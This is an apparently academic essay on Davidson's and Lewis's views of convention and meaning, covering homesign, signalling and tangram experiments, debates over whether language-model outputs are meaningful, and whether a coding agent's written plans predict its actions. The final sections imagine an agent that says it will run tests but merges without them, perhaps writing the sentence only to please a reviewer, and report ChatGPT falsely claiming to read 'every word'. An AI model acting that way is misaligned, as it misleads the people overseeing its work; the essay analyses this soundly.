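Begby's better argument is that researchers who report these failures also describe the same children as sociable and at ease with their signing classmates. He thinks nobody could ask questions, volunteer information and check that others had understood without some grasp of what those people knew. Even homesigners, who have the least access to language, adapt their gestures to their audience.

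The other person's blank face might explain why a homesigner repeats a gesture, but it doesn't explain why he first makes sure that the person can see what he is gesturing about. de Vos (2023), in *Cognitive pragmatics*, proposes using homesign conversations to test whether people's skill in using context is the foundation of their linguistic abilities or a product of them. The behaviour Begby describes favours the first answer, but it doesn't refute Davidson, who could count homesign as a language and say that homesigners have the beliefs because they have a language.

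### Inventing signals in the laboratory

Experimenters can't ethically keep people away from language, but they can stop them from using it for an hour or two. In a 2005 study by Bruno Galantucci, pairs of adults at separate computers each moved a figure around a virtual building with several rooms. Each player could see only the room their own figure was in, and to win, both figures had to end up in the same room. The players could send each other marks by drawing on a pad, but the pad distorted the pen's movements so that letters and ordinary drawings came out as useless squiggles.

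Most pairs still developed a working set of signs. Some used a mark based on the symbol on a room's floor, while others numbered the rooms and made as many strokes as the room's number. Each pair had to find its own solution because the task did not favour one kind of sign over another.

Galantucci's players shared a language, a goal and the knowledge that the pad was for sending signals. In 2009, Thomas Scott-Phillips, Simon Kirby and Graham Ritchie removed the last of these. Each of their players controlled a figure in a box of four coloured squares. Players could see both figures move, but not the colours in the other's box. They scored a point if both figures finished on the same colour. Players could signal only by moving their figures, which they also had to do to reach a square. A player who wanted to communicate therefore had to make it clear that a movement was meant as a signal.

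Some pairs never managed it. Those who did often began by settling on a favourite colour without any signal. Suppose both players are used to finishing on red. Then one player has no red square, so he runs back and forth, which couldn't help him get anywhere. His partner expected him to go to red, so she guesses from his odd behaviour that red isn't available. She tries blue, it works, and running back and forth comes to mean blue.

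In such a pair, the players share a habit before the first signal, and the signal works because it departs from what the partner expects. The habit of going to red, which is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, helps make communication possible. But the players already shared a language and had read the game's rules in it, so this doesn't contradict Davidson's claim that creatures without language can't have conventions.

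Neither study shows whether a signal needs to keep its meaning. Jennifer Misyak, Takao Noguchi and Nick Chater tested this in 2016 with a game in which one player had to find bananas hidden in boxes and avoid scorpions. A helper could see inside the boxes but could communicate only by placing tokens on them. If one box held a banana and the rest held scorpions, the helper would naturally mark the banana. If only one box held a scorpion and the helper had a single token, marking the scorpion was more useful. Players understood this, so the same token meant "open this box" on one turn and "leave this box alone" on another.

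This is the best experimental support for Davidson's claim that people can communicate without interpreting the same signal consistently. The players relied on what both could see of the boxes and tokens, and each expected the other to reason from it. A defender of Lewis can reply that they were following a more general regularity, such as placing the token wherever it helps most, but they hadn't agreed on that rule or learned it from precedent. Each would have thought it sensible on the first turn, and Sugden said people need this kind of shared judgement before they can have a convention.

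Some signals take less reasoning than this to understand. In 2021, Aleksandra Ćwiek and colleagues played people vocal sounds that English speakers had invented for meanings such as "sleep", "water" and "tiger". The listeners spoke 28 languages from 12 language families, and each language group chose the intended meaning more often than chance. A snoring noise can suggest sleep to people who share no language because they have all heard somebody snore.

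Such a sound isn't arbitrary, so its first use doesn't depend on a convention. Ruth and Kurt could begin this way, much as Kurt could hold his palm out to the rain. But the listeners chose from a list of possible meanings, and an interpreter in an unfamiliar country has no such list. It is also easier to convey "tiger" by imitation than "last week's weather".

### From a description to a name

People who share a language can still lack words for what they want to talk about. Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs studied this in 1986 with tangrams, abstract figures made from a few geometric shapes. Two people sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same twelve figures. One, the director, had to get the other to put the figures in a particular order. They did the task six times, with a new order each time.

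In the first round, one director described a figure as looking like a person ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front. In the second and third rounds she still mentioned the skating and the two arms, but in fewer words. By the fourth round she was calling it "the ice skater", and in the sixth and last round she said only those three words. On average, directors used about 41 words for each figure in the first round and about eight in the last.

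*From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the later research on such tasks. In one example, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" shrinks to "martini" after a few repetitions. Practice at describing the figure can't fully explain this. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds with someone who hadn't heard the earlier descriptions, and the speakers went back to long descriptions before shortening them again with the new partner. Listeners made mistakes only about 2 per cent of the time, so the speakers had judged well how much each partner needed to hear.

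Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found in 1966 that speakers shortened their descriptions even when the listener couldn't reply, as long as they learned that the listener was choosing correctly. If they were told that the listener kept making mistakes, their descriptions stayed long.

People who hear only the later rounds often can't tell what "martini" refers to. Jane is in a similar position in Lazurca's example, though she lacks a rule for "auspicious" rather than knowledge of earlier rounds. The listeners' difficulty supports Davidson's view that a dictionary isn't enough, since no dictionary connects "martini" with this arrangement of triangles. Dummett could answer that "martini" is short for a description that used English words in their normal senses. That is plausible in the second round, when both people remember the description, but less so in the sixth, when the word works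 as a name.

The pair's use of "martini" also comes to fit Lewis's definition fairly well. Both people expect the other to use it for this figure, both want to be understood, and another word would have done. An experiment by Susan Brennan and Clark (1996) shows people following such a precedent. Speakers could call a shoe "the shoe" when it appeared among objects of other kinds, but they switched to something more specific, such as "the pennyloafer", when it appeared with other shoes. After the other shoes disappeared, many speakers went on saying "the pennyloafer", although "the shoe" would have been enough again.

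So after a few minutes a pair can have a convention that explains why short phrases succeed, but not how they understood each other in the first round. For that they used ordinary English and the ability to see an ice skater in a few triangles. These experiments therefore show how people extend a language, but not whether people without one could communicate.

### One partner and everyone else

Hawkins and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why descriptions get shorter and why speakers return to longer ones with a stranger. They explicitly connect it with Davidson's prior and passing theories. In the model, a speaker has expectations about how people in general will interpret a word, and separate expectations about each partner. She starts from the general expectations with a new partner and adjusts her expectations about that partner after every exchange.

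Suppose only two figures are on the table, and the speaker wants her listener to choose the one on the left. She has two words that might suit it, "skater" and "dancer". For each word, she thinks this listener has a 55 per cent chance of taking it to mean the left-hand figure and a 45 per cent chance of taking it to mean the other.

If the speaker uses one word, there is a 45 per cent chance that the listener will confidently choose the wrong figure. If she uses two, he does so only when both words suggest the wrong figure, and the probability of that is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20 per cent. In about half of cases the two words conflict and he has to guess. Because half of those guesses will be wrong, the longer phrase succeeds no more often than the single word, but it is much less likely to mislead him. In the model, misleading a listener is far worse than leaving him unsure, so the speaker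 begins with the longer phrase.

Now suppose he picks the left-hand figure. She didn't know how he would interpret her words, but some interpretations make this choice more likely than others. The table shows how her expectations change if we ignore the model's allowance for forgetting.

| How the listener takes the two words | Before speaking | Chance of a correct choice | After one success | After two successes |
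|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both mean the left-hand figure** | 30% | 100% | 55% | 71% |
| **They conflict** | 50% | 50% | 45% | 29% |
| **Both mean the other figure** | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Chance that he takes "skater" correctly** | 55% | | 78% | 85% |

Each of the first three figures in the "after one success" column is the starting probability multiplied by the chance of a correct choice, then divided by the total so that the three add up to 100 per cent. "Skater" works if both words mean the left-hand figure (55 per cent) and in half of the cases where the words conflict (22.5 per cent), for a total of about 78 per cent.

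As the speaker becomes more confident, the second word adds less but still takes effort to say, so she drops it after a few successes. In 1,000 simulated conversations, the average length of a description fell from about one and a half words to about one.

What she learns also changes her expectations about other people, but only slightly, because one listener might be unusual. With the next stranger she will again use a longer description. If several partners in turn accept "skater", she will start to expect anyone in her community to accept it, and will use it from the beginning. Nicolas Fay and colleagues had found something similar in 2010. In their groups of eight, each person communicated through drawings with the other seven in turn. People at first treated each new partner as a stranger, but with later partners they increasingly began with the drawings they had already settled on.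 There were only four groups, so this is suggestive at best.

The model partly supports both philosophers. As Davidson said, a speaker can be understood because of what she expects of one person, whatever the community does. But she has to start with some expectation, and with a stranger she bases it on what she has learned about speakers in general. Lepore and Ludwig described knowledge of a public language in much the same way.

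Davidson would probably object that the model turns "wit, luck, and wisdom" into a calculation. The calculation is possible because Hawkins and colleagues decided in advance which figures the words could mean. They also assumed that after each turn both people learn which figure the speaker intended and which one the listener chose. Mrs Malaprop's hearer has no list of possible meanings for "epitaphs" and isn't told afterwards whether the guess was correct. So the model describes how people might choose between interpretations, but not how they think of them.

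It also shows how a misunderstanding can last. If the listener chooses the wrong figure, he learns what the speaker meant by "skater", and she learns how he understood it. If each then adopts the other's use of the word, they will still disagree and will need further exchanges to settle on one use.

People form expectations about groups as well as about single partners and people in general. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an experiment in which British listeners heard single words and said what came to mind. They more often thought of the cover of a car engine when "bonnet" was spoken in a British accent, and of a hat when it was spoken in an American accent. Listeners still leaned towards the American meaning when the experimenters removed the accent from "bonnet" and played it among other words in an American voice, so the effect didn't depend only on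 how the word itself sounded.

Such expectations can also mislead people. In another experiment that Wu and Cai describe, listeners had been clicking on pictures of imaginary creatures when a voice told them to click on the "ferry", a word that sounds like "fairy" in the local dialect. The screen showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy. Listeners chose the mermaid more often if the speaker was non-native and had already made mistakes. They seem to have relied less on her words and more on their own guess about what she wanted. Davidson is right that hearers adapt their interpretation to the speaker, but adapting doesn't always bring them closer to what she means.

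### Shorthand from a language model

Language models can take part in the same naming tasks as people. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi reported in 2024 that the models they tested didn't shorten their descriptions as people do unless strongly instructed to. They kept giving full descriptions when a word or two would have been enough. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

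Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to communicate more efficiently. One copy of the model described a picture and another guessed which picture it was, and both had a record of the earlier turns. At each turn the first copy produced four descriptions, and the training favoured the shortest one that led to a correct guess.

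The trained model then described pictures to people, who had to choose the right one from four. Sixty-five people took part with photographs and 60 with tangrams. Over a game with photographs, the model's descriptions became 41 per cent shorter and people's success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, the descriptions became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. People also answered faster than with models that hadn't been trained in this way.

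Training for both success and brevity mattered. A model trained only to succeed made its descriptions 7 per cent longer as the game went on, while one trained only to be brief was harder to understand. The training never rewarded a model for using fewer words than in an earlier round. Shorter descriptions became better choices because the earlier rounds had made them easier to understand. Hawkins and colleagues explain the change in people the same way.

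The trained model and its partners shared far more than Ruth and Kurt did. The model had learned from a huge amount of human language, and its descriptions were in English from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether communication could begin without conventions. It does suggest that a speaker can develop shorthand with a partner without an explicit model of what that partner expects, since Vaduguru and colleagues didn't give the trained model one. They can't rule out that the trained model learned to track those expectations in some other form.

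The model's shorthand is also less durable than a person's. Its internal settings stay the same during a game, and it adapts only because the earlier turns are part of its input. If the same person came back the next day and the record was gone, she might still remember what the two of them had called a picture, but the model would have to describe it as if to a stranger. What it had learned from her also wouldn't affect how it began with the next person. In Hawkins and colleagues' account, that kind of carryover is how a name between two people can spread to a community.

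## Where could the meaning of a language model's sentences come from?

The model that learned to shorten its descriptions produced phrases that led people to the right picture. This doesn't show whether the phrases meant anything, because walkers can also find their way by a row of stones that nobody placed on purpose.

Philosophers' answers depend on how they think human speech gets its meaning. If words get their meaning from the speaker's intentions, a model's sentences may have no meaning. If words get their meaning from convention, a model's sentences might inherit theirs from the people whose writing it learned from. And if a system has whatever beliefs and intentions best make sense of its behaviour, a model might have intentions too.

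### A bat in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models' outputs are literally meaningless. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something in a window, believes it is the animal kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a sports bat, as everyone else can see, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her word "bat" stood for the animal because she had the animal in mind, even though the situation and her hearers' interpretation both pointed to the other meaning.

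Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions matter even for words with only one conventional meaning, where a defender of convention could say that intentions have nothing to choose between. They take from Lewis the point that any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Something has to determine that a given use belongs to English, and to one variety of English. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", she means a car's boot if she is speaking British English and footwear if she is speaking Canadian English. Both sets of conventions exist whatever she says, so they can't determine which of them she is following. She can follow one without thinking about conventions, as long as she has a thought about the car and it leads her to say the words.

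Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for denying that models have even such undemanding intentions. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. It uses the same list for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. It learns by predicting the next token, and the same kind of network could learn from sequences of amino acids instead. They conclude that if a model has any beliefs, those beliefs are about which tokens tend to follow which.

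The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that a model adjusts the numbers for a word according to the surrounding text, so "racket" gets different numbers near "serve" than near "din". They cite strong evidence that models distinguish fine shades of meaning this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as a connection from an inner representation to behaviour, and a state that responds to talk of flying mammals and then leads to the output "bat" looks like a candidate. They would presumably answer that the state represents only which tokens go together. The disagreement is then about what makes an inner state about animals rather than just about the word "bat".

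People learn a lot from a language model's outputs, which is puzzling if those outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by saying that readers supply the meaning. If an ant happened to trace Sita's sentence in the sand, she could read it by pretending that an English speaker had written it. They call the result ersatz meaning. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions a bat, the reader thinks of the animal because only that makes the answer relevant. But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, there is no fact about whether the chatbot's word stood for the animal or the kind of bat used in sports, so a reader who thought of the sports bat wouldn't strictly have misunderstood it.

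### "Rats" for "cats"

Stone and Stojnić think that denying meaning to chatbots' sentences makes it too hard to say what is wrong with chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies included the assurance that it was reading "every word" and praise for lines that, as she pointed out, she hadn't written. The natural complaint is that these sentences were false. But if they had no meaning, they weren't false, and she could complain only about what they led her to imagine.

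Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack the intentions philosophers have in mind. Developers train them to produce text that people rate highly, which is different from aiming to get a particular thought across. For example, training might favour the word "yes" whatever it expresses. Such a chatbot might answer "Which is right, P or Q? I think it's P" with "Yes, it's P" when P is right and "Yes, it's Q" when Q is.

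Stone and Stojnić deny that words need a speaker's intentions to have a meaning, even when the speaker is a person. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. She loses the point even if everyone realises that it was a slip. Stone and Stojnić conclude that her sentence was false, so "rats" meant rats although she never intended to say it. On their account, which word someone has used depends on which item the process of speaking selected from her mental vocabulary, and the word's history gives it its meaning. For example, "racket" in the sporting sense goes back through French to Arabic, while "racket" meaning noise began as an imitation of the sound. A chatbot also selects items that it acquired from people's uses, so its words have the same histories. It needn't take part in the conventions itself, just as a chess program's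 outputs are moves in chess although the program doesn't follow the rules intentionally.

The quiz is good evidence that a sentence can mean something its speaker didn't intend, but weaker evidence that a sentence can have a meaning when nobody intends anything, because the contestant was trying to speak English and to answer the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that her general intention to speak English made "rats" mean rats. The judgement that it meant rats also depends partly on the rules of quizzes. A friend who heard the same slip over dinner would assume she was talking about cats.

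The two sides also disagree about pronouns. When people hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", they tend to think the speaker has made a mistake, as though "her" referred to Reagan, unless the speaker stresses "her". The sentence would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher, so Stone and Stojnić infer that a rule of language determines what the pronoun refers to, whatever the speaker intends. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses, and they think only the speaker's intention can determine which reading is correct. The Thatcher example shows that a rule can exclude a sensible reading, but not that rules always leave exactly one.

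### Photocopies and new names

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, although the copier has no intentions. It would be about him even if the page had blown into the machine by accident. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether a model's text could get its meaning from human text in a similar way. They develop Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written.

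The obvious difficulty is that models produce sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach it through simpler machines.

| Machine | Its single words | Its new sentences |
|---|---|---|
| **Photocopier** | Meaningful, as copies | It makes none |
| **Program that picks words at random from human text** | Meaningful, as copies | Meaningless, because any sense they make is an accident |
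| **Program that swaps the names in a human sentence** | Meaningful, as copies | Meaningful, because it keeps the structure of the original |
| **Language model** | Meaningful, as copies | Meaningful, because it learns from understandable text and reliably produces understandable text |

The name-swapping program might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but makes sense. A language model doesn't work from a single original, but it would produce gibberish if it had learned from gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the model's sentences inherit from human sentences something that makes their words make sense together.

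Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the model responds only to patterns in the text. If people had written the same strings of letters in a language with wildly different meanings, the model would have turned out the same. But a photocopier would also have made the same marks from a page in that language, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald can reply that the model's sentences would then have had the other language's meanings. A better objection is that a photocopy repeats a whole sentence that somebody meant, while nobody has ever meant a new sentence that the model produces.

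Lederman and Mahowald think new names pose a more serious problem. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had used it for him in the text the model learned from, the model had no earlier use to copy. The problem is even clearer when a model draws a picture with typed characters, names parts of it and describes it using those names, because the parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

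Human intentions might give the name its meaning in some other way. The people who rate a model's answers during training may tie its words to human purposes, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without this training could do the task too. The user might intend the name to stand for whoever fits the description, but a program that produces random prompts could make the same request by chance. Or readers might give the name its meaning through what they can learn from it, a view that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever developed in 2021. Lederman and Mahowald respond by imagining a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain". People could learn about the weather from the croak, but it wouldn't be an English word.

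Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, traces the meaning of ChatGPT's sentences to its designers. A thermostat's display can be true although the thermostat intends nothing, because people designed it to show the temperature. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's designers likewise built it to give true answers to questions, which is why its sentences can be true or false. He supports this with Davidson's thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. Davidson held that this Swampman would mean nothing by the sounds it made. Wheeler says the same about a language model that arose by accident and had never learned from human writing.

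The designers' intentions seem too general to explain the new name. The thermostat's designer decided what its numbers would stand for, but no engineer decided who Marion Starlight would be. Lederman and Mahowald add that one team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.

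Stone and Stojnić think the facts can determine what a new name stands for. Suppose a friend playing the same game has Paul Barras in mind, another figure of the French Revolution, but muddles the history and gives the same description of Marion Starlight. Stone and Stojnić judge that her text is about Robespierre, because the description fits him. This is doubtful, because she could say afterwards, "I got that wrong, Starlight wasn't executed", and we would understand that she had been talking about Barras all along.

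### Crediting a model with intentions

On a standard theory, a person who coins a name intends it to stand for something. If a model could have such an intention, the name "Marion Starlight" would raise no special problem. Interpretationism allows for this, since it holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation makes reasonably accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and people can work those predictions out without too much trouble.

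We can explain why a friend buys coffee by saying that she wants some. This is a good explanation because it also predicts that she won't want another after several cups, which nobody could work out from the atoms in her body. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is a bad explanation, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple has this desire. Lederman and Mahowald think a language model may be more like the friend. If someone tells it that Lu is a professor of French history, it may describe Lu as a person who teaches, holds office hours and reads French. In principle the model's internal settings explain this description, but it is much easier to predict if we suppose that the model believes what it was told about Lu.

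The new name would get its meaning in the same way. If the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, it should later give Starlight's birthplace as Arras, where Robespierre was born. If its answers fitted Robespierre in one reply and Napoleon in the next, attributing that intention to it would explain little. Interpretationism doesn't require a system to be conscious or intelligent to have intentions, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude only that new names give some evidence of intentions in this undemanding sense, and they also have some sympathy with the view that the names mean nothing.

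Cappelen and Dever go much further. Stone and Stojnić quote their 2025 claim that "ChatGPT is a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. On this view, it asserts, asks and commands, and has beliefs and desires that its words reflect. They argue from the observation that people make sense of chatbots by attributing many attitudes and abilities to them at once. They think these attributions are so reliable that philosophers should be very cautious about mistrusting them. They would change existing theories of intention if those theories fit only humans.

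Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never say what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT had one. People's readiness to attribute attitudes to a system also doesn't settle whether it has them. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA felt that they were talking to a sympathetic person, although it only used simple pattern-matching to turn their sentences into questions. Lederman and Mahowald's criteria handle this case better, because a description of ELIZA's mechanism predicts its replies, including its blunders, more accurately than attributing any set of beliefs to it would. An interpretationist can therefore say that its users were wrong.

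### If conventions aren't necessary

For Stone and Stojnić, a language model's words can have meaning even if the model has no intentions, because conventions fix what the words mean. Davidson can't leave out intentions, since he holds, as Koťátko notes in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* (2025), that a match between the speaker's intention and the hearer's interpretation is enough for meaning, whether or not it follows convention.

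Suppose a chatbot discussing the adjectives in a poem outputs "a nice derangement of epitaphs". If convention fixes what words mean, the output is about inscriptions on tombs. On Davidson's view, Mrs Malaprop's phrase was about epithets because she intended it to be, so the meaning of the chatbot's output depends on whether the chatbot had a similar intention. If it had none, a reader who takes the output to be about epithets is neither right nor wrong about its meaning.

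The same is true of the chatbot's ordinary sentences. Standard English is good evidence of what a stranger intends, but it can't be evidence of a chatbot's intentions if the chatbot has none. Whether it has any therefore matters more once we give up conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's intention selects among meanings that conventions supply, whereas Davidson holds that the intention determines the meaning, limited only by what the hearer can be expected to work out. Davidson's followers must either accept that a model's sentences are meaningless or find intentions behind them.

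Koťátko thinks Davidson overrates intentions, even in people. He describes how a model could respond to Mrs Malaprop, and his description doesn't refer to anything the model believes or intends. "Derangement" and "epitaphs" are very improbable at that point in the conversation. The model could find words that are probable there, pick the two most similar to hers, and continue as if she had said "arrangement" and "epithets". People also sometimes talk automatically, letting one phrase trigger the next just to keep a conversation going. Koťátko concludes that communicative intentions are not a promising way to distinguish all human conversation from what machines do.

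This is convincing about hearers. A model could arrive at the right passing theory without having any intention, because Mrs Malaprop's intention makes it the right one. When the model is the speaker, a statistical procedure can't take the place of a speaker's intention, because describing the procedure doesn't explain what would make one interpretation of the output correct. Automatic small talk is a harder case for Davidson, although people who make it can usually say what they meant if asked.

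Koťátko also describes a speaker who wants his hearer to misunderstand him. Pavel tells Karel that Martial wrote brilliant epigrams, hoping Karel will hear a remark about epitaphs and amuse the company with his reply. Pavel's intention and Karel's interpretation don't match, yet Pavel seems to have said something about epigrams, which convention easily explains. Davidson could reply that the rest of the company is Pavel's real audience, but not if Pavel played the trick in private.

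If Davidson is nevertheless right, interpretationism seems the natural way to give a model's sentences a meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald cite him as one of its sources. By their definition, Swampman has beliefs and intentions, because it behaves exactly as Davidson would have and the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour equally well. But Davidson denied that its sounds meant anything, because it had no history of dealing with the things it seemed to talk about. He required triangulation as well as successful prediction.

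A language model has a history, but it consists largely of text. Wheeler suggests that the interpreter's corner of the triangle emerges statistically from what people have posted online. It is then unclear what object the model and the interpreter are both reacting to. The picture made of typed characters is the closest thing to such an object, because the user can see it and the model can process the same characters. Suppose the model has drawn a cat and named it Zib. The user objects that Zib has only one ear, and the model adds another. Each has responded to the picture and to the other's response. A model that handles only text can't do this with a rabbit in the grass. At best, its word "rabbit" depends on people's encounters with rabbits, much as Putnam's "elm" depended on people who could recognise elms.

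A model's training on human writing would still matter on this account, because it explains why readers can usually make sense of the model's output by starting from ordinary English. But that training also makes the model's intentions harder to establish, because the model is likely to produce the sentences that go with an intention whether or not it has one. An interpreter therefore also needs to check whether the model's words predict what it does.

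## Can an interpreter rely on the links between a language model's sentences and its actions?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands. Suppose Ruth asks one to fix a bug in a program she shares with her colleagues. The agent writes, "I will run the tests before merging." In ordinary English, this means it will check the changed program before adding its changes to the shared version. The agent may then run the tests or merge without running them.

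A sentence-action link is a regular relation between the sentences a system produces or stores and its later actions. Suppose the agent runs the tests in 90 of the 100 tasks where it wrote this sentence. Ruth learns little from the sentence if the agent also runs the tests in 90 of the 100 tasks where it didn't write it. If it runs them in only 20 of those, the sentence is a useful sign that it will run the tests.

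The sentence might still not cause the action. Perhaps large changes lead the agent both to write the sentence and to run the tests. Ruth can check by deleting the sentence from the agent's record before the agent continues. If the agent runs the tests just as often, the sentence predicts the action without causing it. That is enough for someone who only wants to know what the agent will do, but not for someone who hopes to control the agent by editing its written plan.

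### Plans stored in English

Some agents, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call language agents in *AI Wellbeing*, are built so that their sentences guide what they do. A program stores the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary English, and passes the relevant sentences to a language model whenever the agent has to decide something.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program gave the model this goal and a summary of the resident's important memories. The model wrote a plan for the day, which then went into the resident's memory too. The resident went round the town, invited everyone, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the party.

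Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that for such an agent, to believe something is most plausibly to have a sentence in memory that expresses it, and to desire something is to have one that begins "You desire that". They say the sentences have these roles because the agent's architecture specifies how the model uses them in choosing what to do. If so, an interpreter has a much easier job than Ruth had with Kurt, since she can read the agent's beliefs and desires in its memory file.

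Sentences in a file that looks like English may not have their English meanings. Suppose a programmer adds a step that turns each task into its opposite before storing it, and another that turns it back when the agent needs it. The file now contains "Do not run the tests", and the agent runs them. Anyone who knows about the two steps can still translate the file, so a defender of language agents can say that an interpreter needs to know the architecture as well as English.

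This reply works for steps that somebody wrote. But in a language agent, the program only passes the sentence to the model. The model's next action depends on a vast number of internal settings that came from training, and no line of the program requires "run the tests" to lead to running the tests. The party is some evidence that the model used the stored sentences in roughly their English sense, but that evidence comes from watching the agent, not from its architecture.

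### Would a rulebook help?

A developer might try to secure the link with explicit written rules for what each sentence means or which action must follow it. If the agent's instructions include the rule "Run the tests before every merge," the model has to interpret it. "The tests" could mean all the tests or only those for the changed file. The rule also leaves open whether the tests have to pass and whether the agent may rewrite one that fails. The developer can add definitions, but these can also be interpreted in different ways, as happened when Ruth tried to answer the sceptic by explaining "plus" in terms of counting.

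The developer can also enforce the rule with software that blocks every merge until a certain command has run. The software doesn't depend on how an English sentence is read, and for something as important as a merge it may well be the better safeguard. But then Ruth isn't relying on what the agent wrote, since the tests would run regardless of what it wrote. Somebody also has to judge whether the command checks what Ruth's colleagues care about.

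Software like this covers only what the developer foresaw. If the agent writes, "I'll warn the others before I change anything they depend on", nobody can list in advance every action that would keep or break that promise. So explicit rules can reduce how much interpreting Ruth has to do, but they can't eliminate it.

Davidson's radical interpreter had no rules to go by either. She learned what to expect of Kurt by finding a pattern in what he said and when he said it. Ruth can do the same with the agent, starting from ordinary English and revising her expectations when they fail. A stable pattern can be enough for her to rely on, even if nobody has written it down and she couldn't state it fully herself.

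A sentence usually won't be linked directly to an action, because its meaning doesn't determine its purpose. The agent's sentence about the tests could be part of a plan, or the agent could have written it because reviewers like to see it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, write that knowing two of belief, desire and action often lets us predict the third. Ruth has to attribute beliefs and desires to the agent to predict whether it will run the tests.

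Suppose the model writes the sentence and then merges the code without running any tests. Several explanations fit, and they lead to different expectations about what it will do on the next task.

| Explanation | What Ruth should expect next time |
|---|---|
| **It believed the tests had already run** | It runs them if the record clearly shows that they haven't |
| **It wanted to meet a deadline more than it wanted to test** | It runs them when there is no hurry |
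| **It wrote the sentence to satisfy a reviewer** | It runs them when the reviewer can check, and otherwise may not |
| **The sentence had no bearing on what it did** | It runs them equally often whether or not it has written the sentence |

Goldstein and Harvey Lederman treat this kind of prediction as the test of whether a system has beliefs and desires. Their version of interpretationism, quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), says that an interpreter must be able to predict the system's behaviour well enough by assuming that it acts rationally on its beliefs and desires. Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which geologists accept as real, not as a convenient fiction, because the best theory of the earth's surface includes them. In his view, beliefs and desires are likewise real if they belong to the best theory of an agent's behaviour,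 whatever goes on inside the agent.

Without the requirement of rationality, an interpreter could reconcile any sentence with any action. She could say that the agent wanted to run the tests but wanted even more not to run them on that Tuesday. The principle of charity ruled out such explanations for Kurt, and an interpreter of language models needs a similar restriction.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

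To measure this, Smolin and Wilder asked whether one hidden number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a language model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains.

In the medical domain, each case described a patient, with details such as age, weight and smoking, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, each case was the record of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them are werewolves. The unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, each case described a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two groups would have the higher average result.

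Each model answered sixteen separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, with one answered as a number, one on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening the patient. The other twelve asked for a decision under stated conditions, four in each of three forms. The rows of the table show the matching versions. The last column gives the choice consistent with an estimate that the patient has a 15 per cent chance of having the disease.

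| Screen if the probability is at least | Points won by a bet if the patient has the disease (otherwise it loses 1) | Times worse to miss a case than to screen needlessly | Consistent choice at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 19 | 19 | Screen, or take the bet |
| **10%** | 9 | 9 | Screen, or take the bet |
| **20%** | 4 | 4 | Don't |
| **33.3%** | 2 | 2 | Don't |

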